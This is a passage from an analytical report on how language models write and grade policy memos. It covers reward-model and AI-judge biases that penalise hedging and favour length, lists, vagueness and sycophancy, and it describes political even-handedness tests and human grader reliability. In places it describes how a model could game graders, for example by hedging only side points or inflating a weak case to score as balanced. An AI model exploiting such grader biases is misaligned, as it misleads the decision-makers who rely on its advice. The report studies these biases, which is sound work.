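Models can produce overlong lists for policy decisions without any training on graded memos. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert asked GPT-4o Mini for objectives for six organisational and policy decisions, such as how to evacuate large buildings and how a defence department should manage its energy. Their benchmark was the set of objectives that experienced decision analysts had already published for each decision. For each decision, they tried a simple prompt and a detailed one that explained what makes a good set. They rated the twelve resulting sets from 1 to 7 on nine criteria and asked analysts who had written the original papers to check the ratings.

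| Criterion | What it requires | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | Stakeholders can follow each objective | 6.25 |
| Controllable | The choice of option affects it | 5 |
| Measurable | There is a clear way to measure it | 5 |
| Operational | The necessary information is obtainable | 5 |
| Essential | Only objectives that matter to the choice are included | 3 |
| Nonredundant | Nothing counts twice | 3 |
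| Complete | Everything that might affect the choice is included | 2.75 |
| Decomposable | Each objective can be assessed separately | 2.75 |
| Concise | Similar objectives are grouped together | 2 |

Most objectives were reasonable individually, but the sets were poor. Eleven of the twelve contained exactly 20 objectives, yet they left out important ones. The sets for automated driving omitted speed and comfort, and those for evacuating buildings omitted the risk to rescuers.

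Many of the 20 were what decision analysts call "means objectives", which matter only because they help to achieve something else. A quick response time in a self-driving car, for example, matters because it makes the car safer. Listing both the means and the end can distort a decision. Less traffic in the city centre is valuable largely because it makes buses and deliveries faster, so a memo that lists all three as separate benefits counts part of the gain twice and makes the congestion charge look better than it is.

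The detailed prompt told the model not to include means objectives, but the model included them anyway. The detailed prompt raised the rating in 15 of the 54 pairs and lowered it in 6. For two of the decisions, Simon and Siebert also gave the model advice on how to think of objectives, then an expert critique of its first attempt. Together, the advice and critique cut each list to six objectives. Completeness rose from 3 to 4 for one decision and fell from 5 to 4.5 for the other, so the short lists covered about as much as the long ones.

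Ralph Keeney, who pioneered this approach to setting objectives, thought the two building evacuation lists were better than most individuals could create, but that neither was fit for a good decision analysis. In a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher, *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* (2025), Simon and Siebert say AI "can list what might matter" but can't yet identify what really does.

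The word "yet" is important because GPT-4o Mini is far behind the models of late 2026. Simon and Siebert found broadly similar problems in three other models of the time, although Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote shorter lists. They also didn't rate the experts' sets on the same scale, and they knew the sets they were rating came from a model.

### When is a long list useful?

Completeness belongs on Simon and Siebert's list because a reader can't easily notice what a memo has left out, and a checklist reminds the writer to look. Decision-makers need reminding too, since people often struggle to identify all of their own objectives, according to research by Bond, Carlson and Keeney that Simon and Siebert cite. Simon and Siebert think AI brainstorming can help. Memo B considers only money, so the council wouldn't learn from it how much traffic the charge would remove.

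A minister may also need to know that officials considered something even if it didn't change their advice. Shopkeepers will ask about lost trade whether or not the loss is likely to be large. If the memo records that officials considered this and expected a small effect, the minister can answer them, and anyone who thinks the officials were wrong can challenge their assessment.

A list of considerations replaces weighing them when the reader can't tell which ones could change the decision. Suppose Memo A gives air quality, shopkeepers and the cost of collection a paragraph each, without saying how large any of them is. The cost of collection uses up nine-tenths of the revenue, but nothing in the memo distinguishes it from the other two. The council then has to weigh them itself, with less time and expertise than the analyst had, and may just count the paragraphs for and against.

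Memo A could keep all of its considerations but open with the two or three that decide the matter, say how large each one is, and move the rest to an annex with a line on why each doesn't change the advice. That version would get the same score on the ten-item rubric above as the undifferentiated list.

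## Why do they hedge, sound balanced and still recommend with confidence?

Memo A is full of caveats, yet it strongly recommends the congestion charge. It can do both because the caveats concern shopkeepers, air quality and other side points that don't threaten the recommendation. None of them is about whether the charge would raise enough money to be worth collecting, which is the doubt most likely to overturn the advice.

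Rubrics can give separate credit for caveats and certainty. New Zealand's framework has one element for the limits of the analysis and another for a preferred option with reasons. A memo can meet the first with a paragraph on data quality and the second with a firm recommendation, even if the limits have no bearing on the advice. Under the framework, a memo should also give the probability and size of the risks, but this would expose Memo A's weakness only if the panel looked for the risk that matters most.

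Human writers have their own reasons to hedge. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, cites linguistic research showing that speakers hedge more with people of higher status. Hedging also protects a speaker's credibility, whereas strong claims attract more scrutiny if they turn out wrong. An analyst writing to a minister has both motives. But the minister asked for a recommendation and would notice if it were vague, so the analyst is safer hedging on side points.

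No study seems to have examined where hedges appear in highly graded memos. The evidence comes from shorter texts, and whether hedging helps in those depends heavily on the kind of hedge.

### Informative and empty hedges

A hedge is informative if it gives a probability, a condition or a consequence. A hedge with none of these is empty, because no outcome could show it wrong. The examples below assume that higher parking prices would bring the council 6 million a year.

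| Empty hedge | Informative version | What the rewrite adds |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue may differ from projections. | There is a 70% chance that net revenue will stay under 5 million a year. | A probability |
| Much will depend on implementation. | If collection costs less than 14 million a year, the charge will raise more than higher parking prices would. | A condition |
| The effect on shopkeepers remains uncertain. | Trade could fall by anything from 1% to 5%, but even a 5% fall would not change this advice. | A consequence |

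A writer could put the sentences on the left in a memo about almost any charge in any city without knowing anything about that charge. Writing the ones on the right requires estimating something and working out whether it matters.

A hedge can be informative without being well founded. An analyst can make up a 70% estimate in a second, and on the page it looks the same as one that took a week. Telling them apart takes a record of many forecasts and their outcomes. But the council can at least challenge a made-up probability, or hold the analyst to it later.

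### How graders treat an admission of doubt

Early evidence that graders mark down doubt came from trivia questions. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, used a reward model to score replies to questions about capital cities. Each reply contained only an opening phrase, such as "I think it's", with no answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty 0.82, and openings that expressed doubt -1.86.

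The reward model had learned from human preferences, so Zhou and colleagues also looked at the human choices. Annotators chose doubtful texts 9% less often than plain ones. They also slightly preferred plain texts to those that stressed certainty, so they were penalising doubt more than rewarding displays of confidence. A memo writer can therefore sound confident just by leaving out doubt, because readers take a plain statement as a confident one. When 25 people had to decide whether to rely on an AI's answer or look it up, they relied on plain and emphatically certain answers about equally often, nearly 90% of the time. They chose to look up about 90% of the doubtful ones.

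AI judges can penalize hedging more than people do. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers added phrases like "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing their content. The judges had a reference answer for each one, so the phrases should have made no difference. Yet on one set of correct answers, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 92.7% to 73.7%, and a small Llama model's fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4-turbo's rose slightly, from 86.5% to 88.5%. Human judges' accuracy, measured on a smaller sample, barely changed, from 87.3% to 87.0%.

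Hedging could reverse a ranking. A larger Llama model preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's answers.

Those judges are old, but the bias has persisted in newer graders. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They compared answers that began "The answer is" with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A grader that knows the subject should rank the four possible combinations like this:

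correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

The reward models reversed the last two places in this order, preferring a wrong answer without a hedge to the same wrong answer with one. Hedging correct answers also reduced the models' accuracy at picking them over wrong ones by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues also attached the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence to answers and checked which label each reward model scored highest. A good grader would score "high" highest on correct answers and "low" highest on wrong ones. The correlation between the top-scoring label and correctness was 0.35 for the best model and close to zero for the worst.

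Training on such scores should make a model less likely to express doubt when it is uncertain, and some older evidence suggests that it does. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT and Llama models expressed doubt more often than certainty before training on human feedback, and certainty more often than doubt afterwards. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. Today's models may be better at expressing doubt, but training with the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested would still push them to express less of it.

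### Changing one feature at a time

A lot of vague writing gets high marks, which may seem odd if graders dislike doubt. The reason is hard to find by looking at ordinary texts, because their features tend to occur together. For example, a longer answer usually has more headings and may also contain more information.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used paired rewrites to test five features separately: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to take that feature back out. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so any quirks from the rewriting were likely to be in both. They made 100 pairs for each feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

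Their example of vagueness is an answer about exercise. The specific version explains that regular exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague version gives the reader less information despite making more claims, namely that exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health and enhances well-being.

Overall, four reward models and three AI judges chose the structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1%. People liked structure nearly as much, so the reward models disagreed with them on only about one pair in eight. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. The AI judges disagreed with people most on length and vagueness. They also preferred the sycophantic version about 75-85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

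Averaged over the five features, the amount of a feature had a correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's preferences and -0.12 with human preferences. The reward model therefore moderately favored features that people, if anything, slightly disliked.

The preference seems to start as a slight tendency in human judgments. In 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data, when only one of two responses contained jargon, people chose that one 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. A model can turn such a tendency into a rule of thumb. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that annotators penalise vagueness less because broad statements are harder to prove false.

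An empty hedge has the same advantage. "The effect on shopkeepers remains uncertain" mentions shopkeepers, sounds careful and can't be wrong. The informative version could be wrong about the 1%, the 5% or the effect on the advice, so a grader looking for errors has more to check, even though it is the better sentence.

Most of the questions in the vagueness test were about research on language processing, where readers want specifics. A council might accept a more general memo, though probably not one that is vague about the main number its decision depends on.

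Retraining partly fixed the problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues took answers that people had rejected, exaggerated one feature in them, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the better answer. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general benchmark hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length, and it rose by about 4 or 5 points for structure and sycophancy. Fixing one bias can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a length penalty produced overconfidence.

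### When does hedging pay?

Some studies find a penalty for hedging, others find a reward, and one finds almost no difference in ratings. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 responses from 21 language models, which 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100 in late 2023. Among responses to the same prompt, a typical increase (one standard deviation) in caution and caveat phrases went with a change of only 0.05 points. The same increase in length went with a gain of 5.56 points, while the same increase in refusals and AI disclaimers went with a loss of 2.14 points.

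In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, on the other hand, caveats clearly helped, since the trained model gained most on safety disclaimers. The results make more sense when grouped by what the hedge is about.

| Kind of hedge | Task | Effect on the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the answer itself | Questions with one right answer (Zhou and colleagues; *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*; Fein and colleagues) | Penalty from reward models and most AI judges |
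| Refusal or AI disclaimer | Everyday and political conversations (Chen and colleagues) | Penalty from people |
| Caution and caveat phrases | The same conversations (Chen and colleagues) | Almost none |
| Safety disclaimers | Medical advice scored with a rubric (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Credit |
| Broad claims without specifics | Mostly research questions (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Credit from models, but not from people |

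A reply to a trivia question is little more than its answer, so any hedge casts doubt on the main claim. In a memo, the main claim is the recommendation. Disclaimers and broad claims are more like side points, such as Memo A's remarks on shopkeepers. If these patterns carry over to memos, a writer who optimizes against a grader would learn to hedge the side points and state the recommendation flatly, as Memo A's author did.

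The human results also conflict. Zhou and colleagues' annotators marked answers down for expressing doubt, while the human judges in the reference-answer experiment almost ignored it. This is probably because the judges could see the right answer and didn't need the writer's confidence as a clue. Someone grading a memo on a congestion charge has little else to go on, so memo panels are probably closer to Zhou and colleagues' annotators.

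The experiments with reward models and AI judges show that phrases like "I'm not entirely sure" lower scores. But that phrase is close to an empty hedge, since it gives no condition or consequence and barely indicates a probability. The experiments don't show whether "there is a 70% chance" would lower scores as much, though experiments with human readers, described below, suggest that it might not.

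### Equal space is not weighing

Balance, like hedging, is easier to see than to assess. If a memo gives three paragraphs to the case for the charge and three to the case against it, it will look fair, but the council still won't know that the paragraph on the cost of collection matters more than the other five. Weighing the sides means saying how much each argument counts and why, which often takes unequal space.

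Giving each side equal space can even mislead readers. In Stone's example, the evidence was five to one against drug testing, but readers couldn't tell that from "Some studies find that drug testing helps, while others do not."

Readers may also mistake length for balance. Chen and colleagues found that people thought longer responses covered more viewpoints. This impression was about as closely related to length as to phrases that introduce a viewpoint. Longer responses may have covered more viewpoints, so this doesn't prove that readers were mistaken. But longer responses also earned more points in conversations about controversial topics, where balance matters most.

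AI developers now measure balance on political questions. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. An AI judge compares the two responses, and the pair counts as even-handed only if the judge finds them similarly helpful. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

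The test can catch a model that writes three careful paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other. The judge also considers the evidence in each response. But the score depends on whether the two responses are equally good, so two equally weak essays could pass. Suppose one prompt asks for the case that the congestion charge would raise worthwhile revenue, and the other for the case that it wouldn't. Since 18 of every 20 million raised would be spent on collection, honest essays would differ a lot in strength. A model could raise its score by making the weaker case look as strong as the other.

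Anthropic also scores "opposing perspectives", which it presents as a sign of how often a model considers counterarguments. In its *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the judge rates hedging from 1, for a clear, direct argument, to 5, for a response so hedged that its position is hard to make out. Opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats all count as hedging. The published score is the percentage of responses that the judge would probably rate 4 or 5, and Opus 4.1 scored 46%. A memo that buried its advice under qualifications would therefore count as offering opposing perspectives, but one that raised the best objection to its advice and answered it in two sentences might not.

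Anthropic treats even-handedness as the main measure and doesn't claim that every response should score 5 for hedging. But combining the three things makes it impossible to tell an informative hedge from an empty one. *Jagged Judges* (2026) gives its AI judge much the same definition, so the practice isn't limited to one company.

In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), an AI judge scores answers to about 500 questions for five faults, including presenting political opinions as the model's own and asymmetric coverage. Asymmetric coverage means stressing one perspective or leaving others out when several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user hasn't asked for one side. An answer can still weigh views under this definition, because a view with no legitimate support doesn't need equal coverage. But *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that political traditions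 disagree about what a "legitimate viewpoint" is, so the judge has to pick a meaning, and some of the weighing happens where the reader can't see it.

Both tests are for chat assistants, where there is good reason not to push users towards a party. A policy memo is different because its reader has asked for a recommendation. A model trained to avoid taking sides might still give each side equal space in the body of a memo, then add a firm recommendation because the instructions require one. This would produce the combination in Memo A, though nobody seems to have tested whether such training has this effect.

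### Manski on incredible certitude

Policy analysts sounded too sure long before language models did. The economist Charles Manski named the problem in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), where "incredible" literally means "not believable". Analysts can usually reach a strong conclusion by making strong assumptions, but the stronger the assumptions, the less believable the conclusion. Manski calls this the law of decreasing credibility. The certainty in the final report comes from the assumptions, and readers may never see how much depends on them.

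One of Manski's main examples is the US Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what proposed laws will cost. In March 2010 it told Congress that the health care legislation then under debate would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. It gave no range, although the result depended on how employers, insurers and patients would respond to untested rules. Manski calls this a conventional certitude, a number that people agree to treat as true whether or not it is. He thought well of the office's staff but objected to the practice of requiring a single number.

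Sometimes two confident analyses contradict each other. In the 1990s, RAND concluded that treating heavy users was a cheaper way to reduce cocaine use than intercepting supplies. The Institute for Defense Analyses produced a much more favourable estimate for interception. Manski chaired a National Research Council committee that examined both studies and found neither a sound basis for policy. A minister who had read only one of them would have had a clear recommendation without knowing how weak its basis was.

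Manski blames incentives. Scientists reward strong new findings, and the public rewards simple analyses that lead to unequivocal recommendations. Analysts were already optimizing against these human graders, and an AI judge that penalises doubt would strengthen their incentive to sound certain.

### Why readers believe advisers who sound sure

One explanation is what psychologists call the confidence heuristic, the tendency to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers* (2004), Paul Price and Eric Stone asked people to compare two imaginary financial advisers, who gave the probability that various shares would rise. One was well calibrated, and the other gave more extreme probabilities than the results justified. People tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think that adviser knew more.

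Treating confidence as a sign of expertise is often reasonable, because people who know a subject well tend to be surer about it. It fails when sounding confident requires no expertise, as with a model that has learned which tone scores well.

Confidence can backfire when readers discover mistakes. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had people judge witnesses in mock trials. An error hurt a witness's credibility more when the witness had been confident about the mistaken detail than when they had expressed doubt. After the error came out, the less confident witness could even seem more credible.

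But this correction depends on finding out whether the advice was right, and the results of policy advice often come late or never. Even quick feedback may not fully restore good judgment. In another of Zhou and colleagues' trivia games, players learned after every question whether the AI had been right. In the first 20 rounds, some players saw five wrong answers delivered with confidence, while others saw five correct answers delivered with doubt. In the later rounds, when the AI's confidence matched its accuracy, the first group made the right choice 86% of the time and the second group 98%. Each group had only about 25 players, and trivia is far from policy, but policy readers would have much less feedback to learn from.

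None of this shows that readers dislike uncertainty itself. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants made forecasts after receiving advice. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range or a numerical probability, or who said that one outcome was more likely than another. When they had to choose between an adviser who gave certain advice and one who gave uncertain advice, they more often chose the latter.

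So a writer can sound confident while giving uncertain advice, as long as the uncertainty is specific. An analyst who writes "We aren't sure how much the charge would raise" sounds as if they haven't done the work. Writing "We put the chance of raising more than 5 million at 30%" avoids that impression and shows the council how uncertain the revenue is. Gaertig and Simmons's participants were forecasting events such as sports results, so ministers or AI judges may or may not react in the same way.

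### A clear recommendation with honest odds

The usual reply to Manski is that decision-makers have to decide. A minister must either introduce a charge or not, and a memo that only lists uncertainties leaves the hardest part of the job to someone with less time for it. Manski himself repeats a story about President Lyndon Johnson, whose economist offered him a range for a forecast. Johnson is said to have replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Ranges are also politically risky because an opponent can quote the worse end as if it were the forecast.

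This is a good argument for making a clear recommendation, but a weaker one for hiding uncertainty about the outcome. Manski proposed only that the Congressional Budget Office produce a low and a high estimate for each bill and, if it must give a single figure, choose one within that range. Advice can be just as firm with a range, because an analyst can be sure which option is the better choice without being sure how it will turn out.

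Take the congestion charge again. Suppose there is a 70% chance that it would net 2 million a year and a 30% chance that it would net 9 million, because drivers might accept a cheaper collection system. The expected net revenue is

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.1 million

Higher parking prices would bring in 6 million. If revenue is all that matters, parking prices are the better choice, and they remain so unless the chance of the good outcome is above 57%. An analyst who thinks it's about 30%, and would be surprised if it were over 50%, can recommend parking prices without hesitation. The opening of the memo might read:

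> We recommend raising parking prices. We expect this to bring in 6 million a year, compared with about 4 million from a congestion charge. There is a 30% chance that the charge would raise more. The charge is the better choice if the extra traffic it would remove is worth at least 2 million a year to you.

The first sentence is as direct as anything in Memo A. The other three show the council how good the bet is and which of its values would reverse the advice. They also give the council a forecast to check later, although only a long series of forecasts could show whether the analyst is well calibrated.

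Stating the odds can also reveal a better option. If a trial could show which outcome the charge would produce, the council could introduce the charge only in the 30% of cases where it beats parking prices by 3 million a year. That knowledge would be worth 0.9 million a year on average, so a cheap enough trial would be better than choosing either policy now. A memo that recommended parking prices without stating the odds would give the council no reason to consider a trial.

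## How far can human panels and AI judges be trusted to grade policy analysis?

A grade is only worth trusting if other graders would give roughly the same one, and if memos with high grades contain better judgment than memos with low ones. Suppose three assessors separately give Memo A 4 out of 5. Their agreement is reassuring if each checked the argument and found it sound, but they may all have liked the caveats and never subtracted the 18 million from the 20 million. Researchers know much more about whether graders agree than about whether high grades reflect better judgment, because studying agreement takes only a pile of texts and several people to mark them.

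### How well do human graders agree?

Some of the best evidence comes from intelligence reports, which resemble policy memos but usually don't recommend a policy. After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken 2002 assessment of Iraq's weapons, the US Congress demanded common standards for these reports. The Director of National Intelligence issued them as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). Its nine standards for analytic writing include describing the quality of sources, explaining uncertainty, considering alternatives and arguing clearly. The Director's office also has a rubric for rating reports as poor, fair, good or excellent on most of these standards.

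Researchers at the University of Melbourne had 15 people use a slightly simplified version of this rubric to score 64 reports on made-up intelligence problems. The raters were humanities postgraduates who had marked essays before. They trained together for two hours, until they seemed to interpret the rubric the same way, and then each spent four days scoring all the reports alone. The researchers measured reliability, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between reports rather than between raters. By convention, reliability below 0.40 is poor and 0.60 or above is good.

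| Raters whose scores are averaged | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

So almost two-thirds of the variation in a single rater's scores had nothing to do with the reports. The researchers advised using at least three raters, and expected real intelligence problems to be harder to grade than the self-contained ones in their experiment. Their figures are for simple averages of independent scores, whereas New Zealand's panels debate each paper. The experiment didn't test whether discussion helps.

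Raters disagreed so much about whether a report used visual information well that dropping this one criterion raised the reliability of three raters from 0.61 to 0.76, almost as much as adding three more raters would have.

In a discussion afterwards, raters complained that the rubric encouraged box-ticking. One felt that it rewarded reports just for having headings and separating information, even when they did it badly. Another noticed that a report could score very well for a clear message without answering the question. A third pointed out that a report got a "fair" for stating a probability with no explanation, but lost marks for explaining it wrongly. An analyst who knew this would have reason to leave out the explanation.

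### Rescoring New Zealand's policy papers

In New Zealand, four experienced assessors rescored 52 policy advice papers from 26 agencies without knowing the original scores (Scott, 2023, *Policy Quality Framework Independent Panel Review of Papers*). Most agencies sent one paper that had scored 3 out of 5 and one that had scored 4.

| Original score | Papers | New average | Same score again | Within half a mark |
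|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 3.06 | 44% | 88% |
| 4 | 27 | 3.22 | 19% | 41% |

When a new panel rescored papers that had originally received a 3 ("acceptable") or a 4 ("good"), the gap between the two groups shrank from a full mark to 0.16, which is small enough to be chance. The new panel could barely tell the good papers from the acceptable ones.

Luck alone would produce some of this. A paper that scores 4 was probably a little lucky with its assessors, so its score should fall when a new panel grades it. By the same logic, papers that scored 3 should have risen, since 3.5 is a common score in New Zealand, but their scores hardly changed. The new panel therefore seems to have been stricter as well.

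Scott suggests several reasons. Assessors may be reluctant to give less than a 3 because a low score can hurt an agency's reputation. They may also make allowances for tight deadlines, although the guidance tells them not to. Some may start from a perfect paper and deduct for faults, while others add credit for good practice. Leniency towards one's own agency can't be the whole explanation, because NZIER, an outside institute, had given about half of the original scores, and those fell in a broadly similar way.

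The new panel also had less background information than agency panels, which often know a paper's context or can ask someone who does. Many papers lost marks for not explaining their context. That may be unfair when the minister already knew it, but ministers forget things and sometimes pass papers on to colleagues who never knew.

Papers also lost marks for omitting things that might change a decision, such as the implications for Māori, the views of people outside the agency, a comparison of options, and a plan for delivery. Yet the panel concluded that the papers were largely fit for purpose and would let ministers make informed decisions. Comparing two sets of scores can't show whether the framework has improved policy advice, which Scott calls the most important question.

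### Why agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias

Adding raters removes the errors that differ from one rater to the next, but not the ones they all make. In the earlier model, a score is the sum of true quality, grader bias and noise. Suppose every rater has the same bias, such as a liking for caveats, and that this bias is unrelated to quality. If q is the standard deviation of quality and b that of the bias, then

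correlation between average score and quality = √(reliability × q² / (q² + b²))

The table applies this formula to the reliability figures from Melbourne. The biases are hypothetical.

| Raters | Reliability | Correlation with quality if there is no shared bias | If bias varies as much as quality | If bias varies twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
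| 15 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

Fifteen raters with a strong shared bias would be worse judges of quality than one rater without it (0.42 against 0.60), even though the fifteen would look far more reliable. An agency can't tell from rater agreement which of the last three columns describes its own panel, because reliability is the same in all three. It needs an independent measure of quality.

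### Does good-looking reasoning lead to accurate conclusions?

Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, identify three assumptions behind ICD 203: that different people can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgments. They tested the first two with postgraduates in London. As a benchmark for good reasoning, they used ratings from research team members who knew the problems well.

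In the first experiment, 41 people scored reports after reading the rubric for about half an hour. Their scores correlated only 0.29 with the benchmark. In the second, another 36 people first spent 45 minutes in small groups agreeing on how to score a sample report, and their scores correlated 0.61 with the benchmark. Reliability with three raters also rose from 0.29 to 0.61.

Training may have improved agreement less than it appears. The second experiment used only 13 reports, which the researchers chose because raters had disagreed about them most the first time. Agreement on such reports would probably have risen the second time even without training. After training, raters agreed more closely on the standards for expressing uncertainty, covering alternatives, discussing implications and using visuals. They still disagreed substantially about a report's sources, its logic and the accuracy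 of its judgments, which are closer to what this report calls substance.

The benchmark was also an opinion about reasoning, though a well-informed one. A correlation of 0.61 suggests that people with a little training can approximate the views of people who know a problem well. It doesn't show that the reports either group rated highest reached more accurate conclusions. Marcoci and colleagues explicitly left testing that third assumption for later work.

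One of the nine standards asks for accurate judgments, but someone grading a new report can't know how events will turn out. The rubric instead has raters mark the judgments as "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned". Marcoci and colleagues chose to give these labels 0, 2 and 3 points in their main scoring system. If raters take the labels at face value, "the charge will pay for itself" scores higher than "the charge will pay for itself if collection costs less than 14 million", even when only the second is true. A criterion meant to measure accuracy can therefore end up rewarding certainty.

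Even so, intelligence agencies act on the third assumption, that analysts who follow the right process will be more accurate. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, whom Marcoci and colleagues quote, call this "a massive institutional bet", and the evidence on process is thin. Stephen Coulthart reviewed 12 structured techniques meant to reduce analysts' biases, such as listing competing explanations and checking the evidence against each. Researchers had studied only six of them, three of them credibly, and only one had worked consistently. Other critics warn that a technique that corrects overconfidence may cause underconfidence, and that breaking a judgment into many small ones creates more chances for error.

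The evidence is thin partly because many people in the field thought nobody could measure accuracy. Their reasons included the difficulty of checking a single probability forecast and the differences between intelligence questions. Marcoci and colleagues are persuaded by Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who argue that analysts can at least partly overcome these problems.

### What forecasters' explanations can show

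Forecasting tournaments largely avoid the measurement problem because participants make numerical forecasts on many questions that later have clear answers. Many participants also write a short rationale for each forecast, so researchers can compare the writing with the results.

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) scores features of the rationales for 55,463 forecasts, such as how the forecaster frames the problem and combines different considerations, and correlates the scores with accuracy. The 1,770 forecasters who wrote rationales of at least ten words on ten or more questions were modestly more accurate than the average forecaster on the same questions. But this result links accuracy to how much people participate, not to how well they reason in writing. People who explain ten forecasts may simply care more or spend longer on each one.

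Suppose some feature of the writing does go with accuracy. Whether it would still do so once writers learned to imitate it is a separate question, and no study seems to have tested this. Some simple arithmetic shows why it might not. Imagine that half of all analysts reason well, and that 80% of those who do mention how similar policies worked elsewhere, while only 20% of the others mention it. A memo with such a comparison then has an 80% chance of coming from a good reasoner:

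(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Suppose a rubric gives credit for the comparison, and the weaker analysts start including one 80% of the time, as the good analysts already do. The chance that a memo with the comparison came from a good analyst drops to 50%, which is what the council would have guessed without reading the memo. If all the weaker analysts include it and the good analysts don't change their memos, the chance is 44%, and the comparison becomes slight evidence that the analyst is weaker.

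The loss would be smaller for features that are hard to imitate without doing the work. Anyone can add a sentence about Stockholm, but correctly explaining why its results would or wouldn't carry over to this city takes some understanding of both cities. A grader still has to distinguish a correct explanation from a mere mention.

### An AI judge marks a legal exam

AI judges face the same two tests, and in a Polish experiment one failed the second badly. The entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes about public contracts, includes writing a judgment on a case. Like a policy memo, the judgment has to reach a decision and justify it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models sit the exam under the same time limits as people. The official examiners and GPT-4o both marked the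 models' judgments, and GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Marks for (maximum) | GPT-4.1: examiners / AI judge | Claude 4 Sonnet: examiners / AI judge | Bielik: examiners / AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Style and language (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
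| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so the examiners failed all three models, while the AI judge passed them easily. The judge's style marks for two of the texts were within one mark of the examiners', but it gave the same 8 to the judgment by Bielik, a small Polish model, whose writing the examiners found barely intelligible. It also missed almost all the legal errors. The models had cited provisions that didn't exist or didn't apply, and GPT-4.1 had based part of its argument on a legal problem that wasn't in the case.

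The AI judge marked more generously than the examiners and also ranked the texts differently, putting Claude's judgment above GPT-4.1's. It separated the best text from the worst by 5 marks, where the examiners had seen a gap of 29. Its ranking would still have been useful if it had added the same number of marks to every text.

According to Karp and colleagues, the human examiners also had the impression at first that the judgments were legally sound, and found the errors only on closer reading. A panel that skims its memos might miss such errors.

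The experiment used one exam with three texts, and GPT-4o is an old model. A judge from late 2026 would probably catch many of the false citations, especially if it could look up the statutes. But the judge in this experiment was given the right answer, an advantage no memo grader has.

### Where AI judges do better

RAND, a policy research organization, got much more encouraging results. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared automated graders with experts on four kinds of text: persuasive essays by school pupils, answers about biology, records of AI agents trying to order DNA, and replies to harmful requests. Of the five ways of using a language model as a grader that were tested, giving it the whole rubric in a single prompt worked best. Its scores were 9 to 25 percentage points closer to the experts' than those of the baseline AI graders. In several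 cases it matched or beat non-experts, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

More elaborate methods, such as splitting the rubric into many small criteria, made the scores less accurate. This fits with Gunjal and colleagues' results for a single overall rating.

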